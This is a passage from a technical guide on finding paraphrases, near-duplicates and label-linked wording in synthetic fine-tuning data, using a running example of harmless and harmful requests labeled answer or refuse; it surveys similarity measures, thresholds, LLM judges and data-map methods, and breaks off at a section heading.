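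**ROUGE-L** measures how similar two texts are by the longest series of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both texts. The early Self-Instruct project used it during generation, adding a new instruction only if its score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. This keeps some repetition out of the set, but it requires comparing each new instruction with all the earlier ones.

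### Scores for four pairs of requests

The table compares the seed with three requests from the earlier router example. It also includes another pair with the same meaning: "How do I reset my router password?" and "What are the steps for changing the password on my router?"

| Pair | Same meaning? | Three-word Jaccard | Three-character Jaccard | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and "How can I reset the password on my home router?" | Yes | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
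| Seed and "How do I reset the password on my neighbour's router?" | No | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| "How do I reset my router password?" and "What are the steps for changing the password on my router?" | Yes | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Seed and "How do I hide the camera in my guest bathroom?" | No | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The two questions about changing a router password share the words "my", "router" and "password" but no three-word sequence. They are less alike than the router and camera questions by two of the three measures. Any threshold on those two measures that flags this paraphrase would also flag the camera question, so finding the paraphrase requires a method that compares meaning.

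Two measures give the "can" and "neighbour's" requests the same score, although only the "neighbour's" request changes the meaning. Comparing three-character sequences separates them, but only because "neighbour's" is a long word. Replacing "my" with "his" in the seed also gives 0.81.

### Choosing a threshold

Recent pipelines for fine-tuning data use very different similarity thresholds. CuratorKIT's near-duplicate detector defaults to 0.85 with three-character sequences, while Lago and colleagues used 0.4. CuratorKIT is a general-purpose library, and a high threshold deletes little that a user might want to keep. Lago and colleagues wanted clean comparisons between human and synthetic datasets, so they also removed synthetic examples that nearly copied the human data.

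For ten-word requests, the choice determines whether the search finds any edited copies. With three-word sequences, replacing one word gives a similarity between 0.45 and 0.78, depending on the word's position. A threshold of 0.85 misses all of these edits, while 0.4 catches them all. But replacing both the third and seventh words lowers the similarity to 0.14, so even a threshold of 0.4 misses a rewording with two well-separated changes. With three-character sequences, a threshold of 0.85 would miss all four pairs in the table, and 0.4 would catch the "can" and "neighbour's" pairs.

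A lower threshold also makes a dataset slower to build. In their Spanish and French experiments, Lago and colleagues had to generate many extra examples to have enough left after filtering. This was slow enough that they limited one Spanish set to 2,000 examples. The banding has to change too, because at a similarity of 0.4, 16 bands of 8 rows would catch only about 1% of pairs, compared with 56% for 32 bands of 4 rows.

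A developer can choose a threshold by reading a sample of pairs at each level of similarity and recording how many are redundant. Lee and colleagues looked at the distribution of similarity scores and found few pairs near their cut-off, which suggested that moving it slightly would have changed little. A synthetic set may not have such a gap, because a model can produce every degree of rewording, from one changed word to an entirely new sentence.

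### Shared wording with different meanings

Two texts made from the same template can get a high similarity score even when the few words that differ are the important ones. Lee and colleagues' method matched two web pages that asked visitors to solve a sum, "8 + 8" on one and "7 + 1" on the other, followed by the same instructions. The second page adds almost nothing for a model learning general English, but in a fine-tuning set for arithmetic the two sums would be separate problems with different answers.

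Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-T2I*, had a Llama 3 model write 44.8 million prompts for training image generators. Many of the prompts had similar sentence patterns but differed in important details. The researchers expected MinHash to remove some of these, so they compared embeddings instead, which left about 5.6 million prompts. They don't report how many distinct prompts MinHash would have removed, so their decision shows that the risk is plausible but not how large it is.

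Labels can help prevent this error. If two requests in the running example share most of their words but have opposite labels, the developer should read them before deleting either. One label may be wrong. If both labels are right, both requests should stay in the set for the contrast they provide. Labels don't help when both requests call for a refusal but concern different harms, so the developer also needs to check whether such pairs mean the same thing.

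## Finding paraphrases that share meaning but few words

Counting shared words will never link "Which steps give our Wi-Fi box a new login code?" to its seed, the question about resetting a router password. The usual way to find such paraphrases is to use embeddings to select pairs of texts that are probably alike, then have a language model judge whether each pair means the same thing.

### The usual procedure

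Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, went through all the steps when they built a set of nearly 800,000 synthetic programming examples:

1. Embed every instruction with MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open embedding model.
2. Retrieve each instruction's nearest neighbours with FAISS, a library for fast searches among embeddings.
3. Keep pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90 as candidates.
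4. Have a language model, Gemma-3-27B, judge whether the two instructions are functionally identical.
5. Join the confirmed pairs into clusters and keep one instruction from each.

They added the judge because similar embeddings don't guarantee that two tasks are the same. For example, two sorting problems may differ only in their constraints.

Embeddings are quick to compare. Once a program has scaled every embedding to length 1, it can compute the cosine similarity of two texts by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their embeddings and adding the products. MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers per text, so an ordinary laptop can compare all 50 million pairs in the running example within seconds.

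Larger sets need a way to avoid comparing most pairs, but some shortcuts miss duplicates. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for writing formal mathematical proofs, divides its problems into chunks of 5,000, with 100 problems shared between consecutive chunks, and searches only within each chunk. This would miss rewordings of the same problem that are far apart in the file.

The number of neighbours the search returns also matters. Each synthetic request in the running example has 19 other rewordings in its cluster, so a search that returns five neighbours per request can't find every pair. It can still recover the clusters, because 19 links are enough to connect 20 requests, and the judge has to read at most 50,000 pairs.

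### SemDeDup and the LLM Decontaminator

The embedding part of this procedure follows *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), a method for shrinking web-scale training sets. It first sorts the embeddings into *k* groups with k-means, which places *k* centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then compares texts only within each group, which cuts the number of comparisons for *n* texts from about *n*² to about *n*²/*k*. Among texts more similar than the cut-off, it keeps the one furthest from the group's centre, though keeping a random one worked about as well in the paper's image experiments. NVIDIA still offers the method in NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data.

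Small models trained on the 80% of documents that SemDeDup kept from C4, a collection of web text, did as well as models trained on the 96% that Lee and colleagues' word-matching method kept. Abbas and colleagues removed a larger share of an image collection, cutting half of its 440 million captioned images with little loss of accuracy.

Each cut-off was chosen to reach a desired dataset size, after trying values on 10% of the groups. That is reasonable if the goal is to save computing time, but it doesn't establish that the removed texts meant the same as the ones kept. With strict cut-offs, the method removed C4 documents that followed a template and differed only in a few words, such as a place or a name. With looser ones, it also removed advertisements for Nike shoes that shared a subject but not a template.

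The judge comes from work on decontamination, the removal of training examples that match test items. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions until a word-overlap check no longer caught them. Training on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, raised Llama-2-13B's score from 54.8% to 85.9%.

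The LLM Decontaminator was built to catch rewordings of test items in training data. For each test item, it retrieves the *k* training examples with the most similar embeddings, and GPT-4 judges whether any of them is a rewording. The method needs no similarity cut-off because it always passes *k* candidates to GPT-4, however similar they are. With *k* = 1, it found that Code Alpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions generated from 21 seeds, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in the programming test HumanEval.

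Yang and colleagues also compared detectors on 100 pairs of original and reworded questions mixed with 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores for three MMLU subjects. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are paraphrases) and recall (the share of paraphrase pairs that are flagged), and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
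| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings trained for question answering | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The judge's advantage was that it worked well in all three subjects, though the question-answering embeddings slightly outscored it in algebra and sociology. By contrast, one embedding model nearly failed in US history at the same cut-off of 0.5 that had worked well in the other two subjects.

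### Why a cut-off from one pipeline may fail in another

Recent pipelines use widely different cut-offs for embedding similarity. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity Instruct*, set one for about 9 million instructions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes cleaning up a test of factual knowledge, and *Eye of Judgement* (2025) includes a filter for synthetic instructions in Russian. The table compares their cut-offs with those of Abed and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, who filtered the image-generation prompts.

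| Source | Embedding model | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Du and colleagues | BGE | 0.3 |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Gemini Embedding | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.8 |
| *Eye of Judgement* | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.8 |
| Abed and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.9 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the embedding models, whose scores fall in different parts of the scale. According to BAAI's *bge-base-en* (2023), the documentation for an early BGE model, that model's scores fall between about 0.6 and 1, and a score above 0.5 doesn't mean two sentences are similar. With that model, a cut-off of 0.3 would flag practically every pair. Li, Du and colleagues say they confirmed 0.3 by hand but don't say which version of BGE they used, and later versions spread their scores more widely. The figure would also make sense as a distance, equivalent to a similarity of 0.7, though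 they describe it as a similarity threshold.

The embedding model can't explain all of the variation in cut-offs, since Ma and colleagues and Abed and colleagues used the same model but different cut-offs. Abed and colleagues chose the higher one, even though they had a judge to reject false matches and so could have used the lower one. The cut-off can also depend on the filter's purpose. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, uses 0.70 to remove repeats within the training data and 0.90 to remove training claims that match test claims.

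One similarity cut-off may not work even within a single dataset. Yang and colleagues found that different questions about abstract algebra had much more similar embeddings than different questions about sociology. A cut-off of 0.8 could work for algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra.

High similarity often reflects a shared topic or template. In *From Amateur to Master* (2025), synthetic study material with a similarity above 0.9 to a test question covered the same standard topics without duplicating the question. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and the 0.77 cut-off treated such questions as too similar. Removing them made the test more varied, but they weren't paraphrases, because each was about a different place. Abbas and colleagues' results with C4 suggest that embeddings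 can also match texts merely because they share a template. Ma and colleagues hoped to avoid this mistake by not using MinHash.

Some developers borrow a cut-off anyway. *GSM-SEM* (2026) justifies a cut-off of 0.85 by citing earlier work, some of it from 2003 and 2011, long before current embedding models existed. *Eye of Judgement* uses a better method for part of its filter. For each type of task, it measures how similar expert-written instructions are to one another, then sends a synthetic instruction to a judge if its similarity to another exceeds the 95th percentile of those scores.

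The running example's 2,000 human requests could serve the same purpose. They form about 2 million pairs, nearly all unrelated, so the developer can see how high the chosen embedding model scores unrelated pairs. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores would be far too low, because it would flag about 2.5 million of the set's 50 million pairs. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile would flag about 50,000 unrelated pairs, or somewhat more if the model that wrote the synthetic requests gave unrelated ones a similar style.

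A developer can also weigh several matches together before removing a document. The web-text filter described in *CuraWeb* (2026) adds up penalties from a document's close neighbours, so a single match just above the cut-off isn't enough to remove it.

### False alarms among 50 million pairs

Even a 0.1% error rate is high here because paraphrase pairs are so rare. The 10,000 requests form 49,995,000 pairs. Each cluster of 20 contains 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), so the 400 clusters contain 76,000, or about one pair in 660. If no two seeds or human requests have the same meaning, none of the other 49,919,000 pairs are paraphrases. A detector that found every paraphrase pair but also flagged 0.1% of the others would wrongly flag 49,919 pairs, and only about 60% of the pairs it flagged would be paraphrases.

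| Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flagged pairs that are paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 499,190 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 49,919 | 60% |
| 0.01% | 4,992 | 94% |

Precision also falls as a set grows. A set with ten times as many requests, in clusters of the same size, would have ten times as many paraphrase pairs but a hundred times as many pairs overall. At an error rate of 0.1%, the share of flagged pairs that are paraphrases would drop from 60% to 13%.

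A good score on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a real dataset. Half of the pairs in Yang and colleagues' comparison were rewordings, and only 100 were unrelated, too few to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) took leading models trained to recognise duplicate questions on a roughly balanced dataset and tested them on a realistic mixture, in which almost all pairs were unrelated. Average precision, which is high when a model ranks duplicates above other pairs, was only 2.4%. Training on unrelated pairs that were harder to tell from duplicates raised it to 32.5%.

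These were older models, and a modern judge should do much better. The results are still a reason to test the judge on difficult pairs, such as the requests about "my home router" and "my neighbour's router".

### How accurate a judge can be

The most detailed recent test of a judge comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. For example, a C function for the volume of a sphere duplicates a request for the same calculation in Python. A harder task also counts if it includes the test task.

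They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total, which took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. They compared these embeddings with items from four tests:

- **MBPP:** short Python exercises.
- **CodeForces:** competitive programming problems.
- **MuSR:** long murder mysteries to solve by reasoning.
- **ZebraLogic:** logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid.

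Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, compared each MBPP and CodeForces item with 100 of its closest matches from each of five training datasets. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

The researchers labeled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts posed the same task. When the training task was broader than the test task, it missed 30.4% of duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It mistook at most 5.5% of non-duplicates for duplicates in any category. These rates are rough because most categories had only about 20 pairs, and they apply to programming tasks, not to short everyday requests.

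Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the data. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so a search with *k* = 1 would have missed most of the affected problems. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share that each one removed.

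| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's check for 50 matching characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's check for 13 matching words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash with a 13-word check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings with a cut-off of 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. Even code embeddings, which compare meaning, missed nearly everything at a fixed cut-off of 0.8.

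These figures probably overstate how badly such methods would do on paraphrase clusters, because most of the confirmed pairs weren't ordinary paraphrases. Only 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of a sample of MBPP pairs were rewordings in the same language. In 63% and 43% respectively, the two texts described different problems that the same algorithm solves. The Olmo team had already filtered its data against test sets, which may have removed some of the easier matches.

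### Why chains of pairs can merge unrelated clusters

Suppose the judge worked as well on the running example's requests as it did on programming tasks. It would accept 96% of the 76,000 real pairs, or 72,960. If it also accepted 5.5% of the 49,919 false alarms, it would let through 2,746 false pairs. About 96% of the accepted pairs would then be real, which seems good enough for an audit.

But it would be far from enough for the final step, which joins requests through chains of confirmed pairs. If the false pairs fell at random, each of the 400 clusters would have about nine false links to other clusters. Chaining would very probably merge all 400 into one, along with more than a third of the human requests. Real errors would tend to join clusters on related topics, so they would probably do less damage. With random errors, large merged groups start to appear once clusters average about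 one false link each. To stay below that, the detector and the judge together could make only about 300 false links, compared with 76,000 real pairs.

Researchers who match database records have dealt with this problem for years. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites earlier warnings that one false match can spread when separate rounds of matching are combined. In *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), chaining reduced the F1 score from 0.540 to 0.000 on one dataset and from 0.667 to 0.002 on another, because common values linked unrelated records into huge clusters. Chaining helped on two datasets where the matching was more reliable. In one example with three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi, the program never compared the first with the third, but chaining through the second merged a restaurant in Portland with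 one in Seattle.

The remedy in that paper is to compare small clusters directly before merging them. *TransClean* (2025) uses a related idea to find false matches. If A matches B and B matches C, A should match C, so a matcher that rejects the last pair has probably made a mistake on one of the three pairs.

In the running example, two clusters of 20 have 400 pairs between them. If the clusters belong together, the judge should accept nearly all 400 pairs, whereas a stray false link accounts for just one. A rule that merged clusters only when the judge accepted at least half of a sample of these pairs would block almost all accidental merges. It would require more calls to the judge, and it could leave a real cluster in pieces if the judge rejected the freest rewordings.

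To form paraphrase clusters, the developer should instruct the judge to match two requests only if each asks for everything the other does. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition works in one direction, from a training example to a test item, so chaining its matches can join different tasks. "Sort a list and remove the repeats" covers both "sort a list" and "remove the repeats from a list", but those two aren't duplicates of each other. Asking the judge only whether the same response would suit both requests is too loose, because one short refusal suits thousands of unrelated harmful requests.

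### Effects of semantic duplicates on test scores

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on semantic duplicates changes a model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a test, then measured its accuracy on the other half (shown in the table). The duplicates kept the logic of the originals. For MuSR, a model wrote new stories around the same clues, sometimes changing irrelevant ones.

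| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Similar training examples that weren't duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, and as much with unseen mysteries as with those the model had trained on. They didn't help on ZebraLogic, and one heavily altered version made the model worse. The researchers had found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's earlier training data, which makes the ZebraLogic results hard to interpret.

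Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates.

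| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The two Qwen models already showed a gain after five passes. Olmo didn't, and part of its later gain came from the version without duplicates getting worse. The rate is also natural only for MBPP. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning set.

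The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, a pattern that Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. After training on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3's score on another test of detective stories stayed at about 28%. That is weak evidence, because guessing would score about 24% and the model may have found the stories too hard. MBPP was an exception, as training on its duplicates raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%.

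Examples that were similar to the test items but not duplicates didn't clearly help, and on ZebraLogic they hurt performance. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication, not a shared topic, causes the improvement. The MuSR result doesn't fully support this, because the closest examples in the data had a similarity of only about 0.4 and weren't murder mysteries of that kind. A stronger comparison would have used new mysteries in the same format but with different underlying logic. If those had helped as much, the model would have been learning the format. On MBPP, the difference between 53.6% and 48.8% isn't statistically clear, because each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

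Training on some items raised scores on others from the same source. Under either explanation, a developer who splits the data by cluster should still test the fine-tuned model on requests from a different source.

### Checking the detector on the set itself

Spiesberger and colleagues compared training examples with test items, not with one another, so they didn't look for paraphrase clusters inside Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They also note that deliberate rewordings were relatively scarce in its pre-training data. Their error rates therefore can't be used to predict how many clusters a detector would find in a set like the running example, or how often it would merge two clusters by mistake.

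A developer who recorded the seed of each synthetic request can measure both. The records identify the 76,000 pairs in advance, so the detector's recall is the share of them it finds. If a cluster contains rewordings of two seeds, either the detector made a mistake or the two seeds are requests for the same thing, and the developer can tell which by reading them.

Without such records, the developer can write or generate rewordings of 100 human requests, add them to the set and count how many the detector links to their originals. Some of these rewordings should be as free as the one about the Wi-Fi box, or the test will overstate how many paraphrases the detector finds. To estimate precision, the developer can read 200 randomly chosen flagged pairs. If 60% of them are real paraphrases, the share among all flagged pairs is probably between 53% and 67%.

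## Finding repeated sentence patterns and wording tied to labels

Deduplication compares examples with one another, so it can't detect a pattern shared by thousands of examples with different meanings. In the running example, the 3,600 harmful synthetic commands come from 180 seed requests, each for something different. If the developer kept one rewording per seed, 90% of the remaining synthetic requests would still fit the rule of answering questions and refusing commands. If a model had instead written 8,000 requests about 8,000 different things, in the same proportions, even a perfect paraphrase detector would remove nothing, and the rule would still fit 82% of the whole set.

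A developer can look for repeated wording tied to labels by measuring how often sentence patterns recur, testing whether they predict the label, and then checking which examples a model learns first.

### Measuring repeated sentence patterns

A part-of-speech tagger marks each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. It gives the router question and the camera question the same series of ten tags. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.07 for three-word sequences but 1 for three-tag sequences.

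In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) extracted syntactic templates from large text collections. Their program tags each word with its part of speech, counts each run of four to eight tags, and keeps the 100 most common. One template matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", although the phrases share only the word "a". They ran the search with the open-source package diversity, which by default ignores any pattern that appears in only one or two texts (*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, 2024).

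The choice of tags affects what counts as the same pattern. The detailed tag set that Shaib, Elazar and colleagues used has a separate tag for modal verbs, so changing "How do I" to "How can I" changes the template. A coarser set that marks both "do" and "can" as auxiliaries would give both openings the same template, which suits a search for broad forms such as questions and commands. Taggers also make mistakes. One might label "Email" in "Email my landlord" as a noun, and the search would then miss the command.

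The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. When eight models and GPT-4o summarised film reviews, about 95% of their summaries contained a six-tag template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95, which makes a model's word choices less predictable, left the rate for OLMo-7B at about 97%. Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so the researchers also divided the number of templates by the number of words.

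Their third measure, the compression ratio, doesn't require a list of templates. The program writes all the tags to one file, compresses it with gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier copy, so a repetitive file shrinks more and has a higher ratio. On the film reviews, the ratio was 5.31 for the human-written summaries and between 6.11 and 6.87 for the models'. *SPA* (2026) applies the same measure to synthetic rewritings but describes a lower ratio as the sign of redundancy, which is correct only if the compressed size is divided by the original. A developer should therefore check which size a tool divides by the other.

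Before comparing ratios for short requests, the developer should shuffle each set, because gzip looks back only about 32,000 characters, or very roughly 800 ten-word requests written as tags. The samples should also be the same size and contain texts of similar length, which is why *SPA* cuts every text to 100 words. In the running example, a fair comparison would use 400 human requests and one rewording of each of the 400 seeds. Including all 20 rewordings of each seed would mix repetition within clusters with repetition across them.

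A high score doesn't mean that a model wrote the text or that the text will do harm. Reviews of medical evidence follow a strict format, and 83% of the human-written ones contained a six-tag template, close to the models' average of 88%. A pattern can become a shortcut when it tends to appear with one answer.

### Comparing patterns with labels

The simplest test is to tabulate how often each template appears under each label. A template needs review if it is much more frequent under one label than in the whole set. Shaib and colleagues used this comparison for domains, and it also works for labels.

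Clusters can make a chance link between a template and a label look convincing. Suppose a template occurs in 40 requests that all have the same label. If people wrote the requests separately and the two labels were equally common, a coincidence would be almost impossible. If the requests are two clusters of 20, the two clusters would share a label half the time by chance. The developer should therefore count clusters instead of requests. Even with that correction, a few of 100 templates will look lopsided by chance.

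The table should also separate examples by how they were made. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, recorded how examples were made for a fact-checking task in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Developers create "not enough information" examples in various ways, such as replacing the evidence with a fixed placeholder or choosing a related but inconclusive passage. A model trained on placeholders scored perfectly on test examples with placeholders but recognised none of 54 harder examples that people had confirmed were inconclusive. An ordinary held-out test can't reveal this kind of failure because it contains the same pattern as the training data.

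### Training a deliberately weak classifier

A classifier can combine many patterns that a table would check one at a time. If a classifier given only word counts or sentence form scores well above chance, it can predict much of the label from wording alone, without understanding the request. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), an early example, trained a simple classifier to label premise-hypothesis pairs from the hypothesis alone. The classifier did well because the human writers had habits, such as using "not" in contradictions.

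Wording can be more closely tied to labels in model-written text than in human-written text. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that crowd workers had followed to write SNLI. They trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. BERT, a small language model, reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the three synthetic sets and 72% on SNLI, where guessing would give 33%. A much weaker classifier that used only ten words exceeded 60% on every synthetic set but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

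Proebsting and Poliak also listed give-away words, meaning words for which at least 80% of the hypotheses containing them had the same label. They ranked these by frequency, since a common word affects more examples. The top give-away for contradictions in GPT-4's set was "swimming", which appeared 16,281 times, compared with 1,747 for "sleeping" in an equally large part of SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Deduplicating whole examples would leave most of these repetitions in place, because the premises differ. Some give-aways came from the prompt. "Someone" and "catch", which gave away neutral hypotheses in Llama's set, both appeared in the prompt's sample neutral hypothesis.

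In the running example, a classifier given only whether a request is a question or a command should reach about 82% accuracy on the whole set, with 90% on the synthetic part and 50% on the human part. With 2,000 human requests, accuracy between about 48% and 52% is consistent with chance. The gap between the two parts suggests that the pattern comes from the generation pipeline.

For a classifier that uses word counts, the developer must keep each cluster entirely in either the training or the test part. Suppose form and label were unrelated throughout the set. A random split with 80% for training would put about 15 of the 19 other rewordings of each synthetic test request in the training part. The classifier could then link a word like "router" to the label those rewordings had in training. It might score nearly 100% on synthetic requests and 50% on human ones, or 90% overall, without learning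 any pattern that holds beyond a single cluster. If whole clusters were held out, it would score about 50%, provided no words predicted the label across topics.

Wu and Wei (2026) report in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that in many public safety datasets, the label can be identified from the words alone. When they built their own pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and used those words on the other side in later pairs, so that no single word gave away the label.

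The choice of features determines what the classifier can find. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses 27 features that ignore which words appear, including sentence length, punctuation and the number of line breaks. The combined score indicates whether a surface pattern exists, and a separate score for each feature helps locate it. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for patterns that a developer might not think of by having a language model propose rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains any word from a list.

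### SEA-Guard's word-count filter

Tasawong and colleagues turned a weak classifier into a filter for SEA-Guard's training data. They reasoned that if word counts predict an example's label with high confidence, the example probably repeats a surface pattern and adds little. The filter works in rounds:

1. Give each word a weight that reflects how strongly it goes with each label.
2. Use the weights to predict every example's label.
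3. Remove the 0.2% of examples whose correct labels the classifier predicts most confidently.
4. Recalculate the weights and repeat, for up to 100 rounds, stopping early once the remaining labels are hard to predict and further removal no longer helps.

The weight for word *v* and label *y* is

*p*(*v*, *y*) × log[*p*(*v*, *y*) / (*p*(*v*) × *p*(*y*))]

where *p*(*v*, *y*) is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label, and *p*(*v*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares with each separately. The formula favours common words. Suppose every question in the running example ends in a question mark and no command does. The question mark's weight for "answer" is then 0.41 × ln(0.41/0.25), or about 0.20. A word that appears only in the 20 rewordings of one harmless seed predicts the label perfectly, but its weight is only about 0.0014. The filter is therefore much better suited to finding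 patterns that span many clusters than to finding the clusters themselves.

The filter cut SEA-Guard's data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, which would take about 70 rounds. The model trained on the smaller set performed about as well as the one trained on the full set. This suggests that the removed examples weren't needed, but it doesn't show whether choosing them by word counts mattered, because Tasawong and colleagues didn't compare the filter with removing 130,000 examples at random. A modest random cut might have made little difference too, since performance didn't rise steadily as they increased the data from 200,000 to 600,000 examples. They also didn't test whether the filter made the model less dependent on wording.

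A cut of that size would barely weaken the shortcut in the running example. Even if all 1,300 removed requests fitted the form rule, the rule's accuracy would fall only from 82% to 79%. Reducing it to 50% by deletion alone would require removing 6,400 requests that fit the rule.

### Watching which examples the model learns first

A model that has picked up a shortcut should quickly become confident about the examples that fit it. Lago and colleagues studied how models learn synthetic examples using data maps, a method that Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020. At regular points in training, the program records the probability that the model gives to each example's correct label. It then calculates three numbers:

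- **Confidence** is the average of these probabilities.
- **Variability** is their standard deviation.
- **Correctness** is the share of checks at which the model's top prediction was right.

The table applies these to three invented requests, checked after each of five passes through the data.

| Request | Probability of the given label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
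| Harmless question, "answer" | 0.82, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Harmless command, "answer" | 0.18, 0.30, 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 60% |
| Harmless question, wrongly labeled "refuse" | 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0% |

Under this method, the first request is easy, the second is ambiguous and the third is hard. The model has learned the form rule by the first check, so it gets the harmless command wrong at first, then gets it right as it learns from content.

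A model may be highly confident about an example because its meaning is obvious or because the set contains 19 rewordings of it, so high confidence alone doesn't reveal a shortcut. In the running example, a better test would compare the 500 harmless human-written questions with the 500 harmless human-written commands, since both groups have the same label and no rewordings. If the model learns the questions much sooner, sentence form is a likely reason, though the developer should also check that the commands don't concern more sensitive topics.

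Lago and colleagues compared human and synthetic data on four tasks: rating sentiment, identifying emotions, tagging parts of speech and analysing sentence structure. Several open models wrote the synthetic examples, and the researchers recorded how RoBERTa, an older language model, learned each dataset. Most of the synthetic sets were easier to learn than the human ones for sentiment and emotion, but harder for sentence structure, probably because the models often produced invalid analyses. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even when it explicitly asked for ambiguous examples.

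When the sentiment test was repeated with other models in place of RoBERTa, synthetic examples tended to be easier for some models and harder for others, while human examples showed less of this pattern. Developers should therefore record training dynamics on the model they plan to fine-tune, or on a closely related one.

To test whether the measures could guide data selection, Lago and colleagues trained models on a third of each dataset, chosen by high or low confidence, variability or correctness. They compared these models with ones trained on a random third and on the full set. Performance varied by task, but training on synthetic examples with high correctness tended to give the strongest and most consistent results, especially on test data from a different source. Training on the synthetic examples with the highest confidence, or on the hardest ones, generally gave worse results. With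 human data, even the high-confidence third worked well.

The difference between correctness and confidence is odd because both select examples that the model learns easily. It may be because many examples share the top correctness score, so the highest-correctness third remains fairly mixed, while the highest-confidence third contains only the most predictable examples. That would fit the idea that the easiest synthetic examples rely on surface patterns, but Lago and colleagues didn't test for shortcuts. They had already removed examples with similar wording, so near-duplicates are unlikely to explain the result.

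### When a predictive word is a legitimate cue

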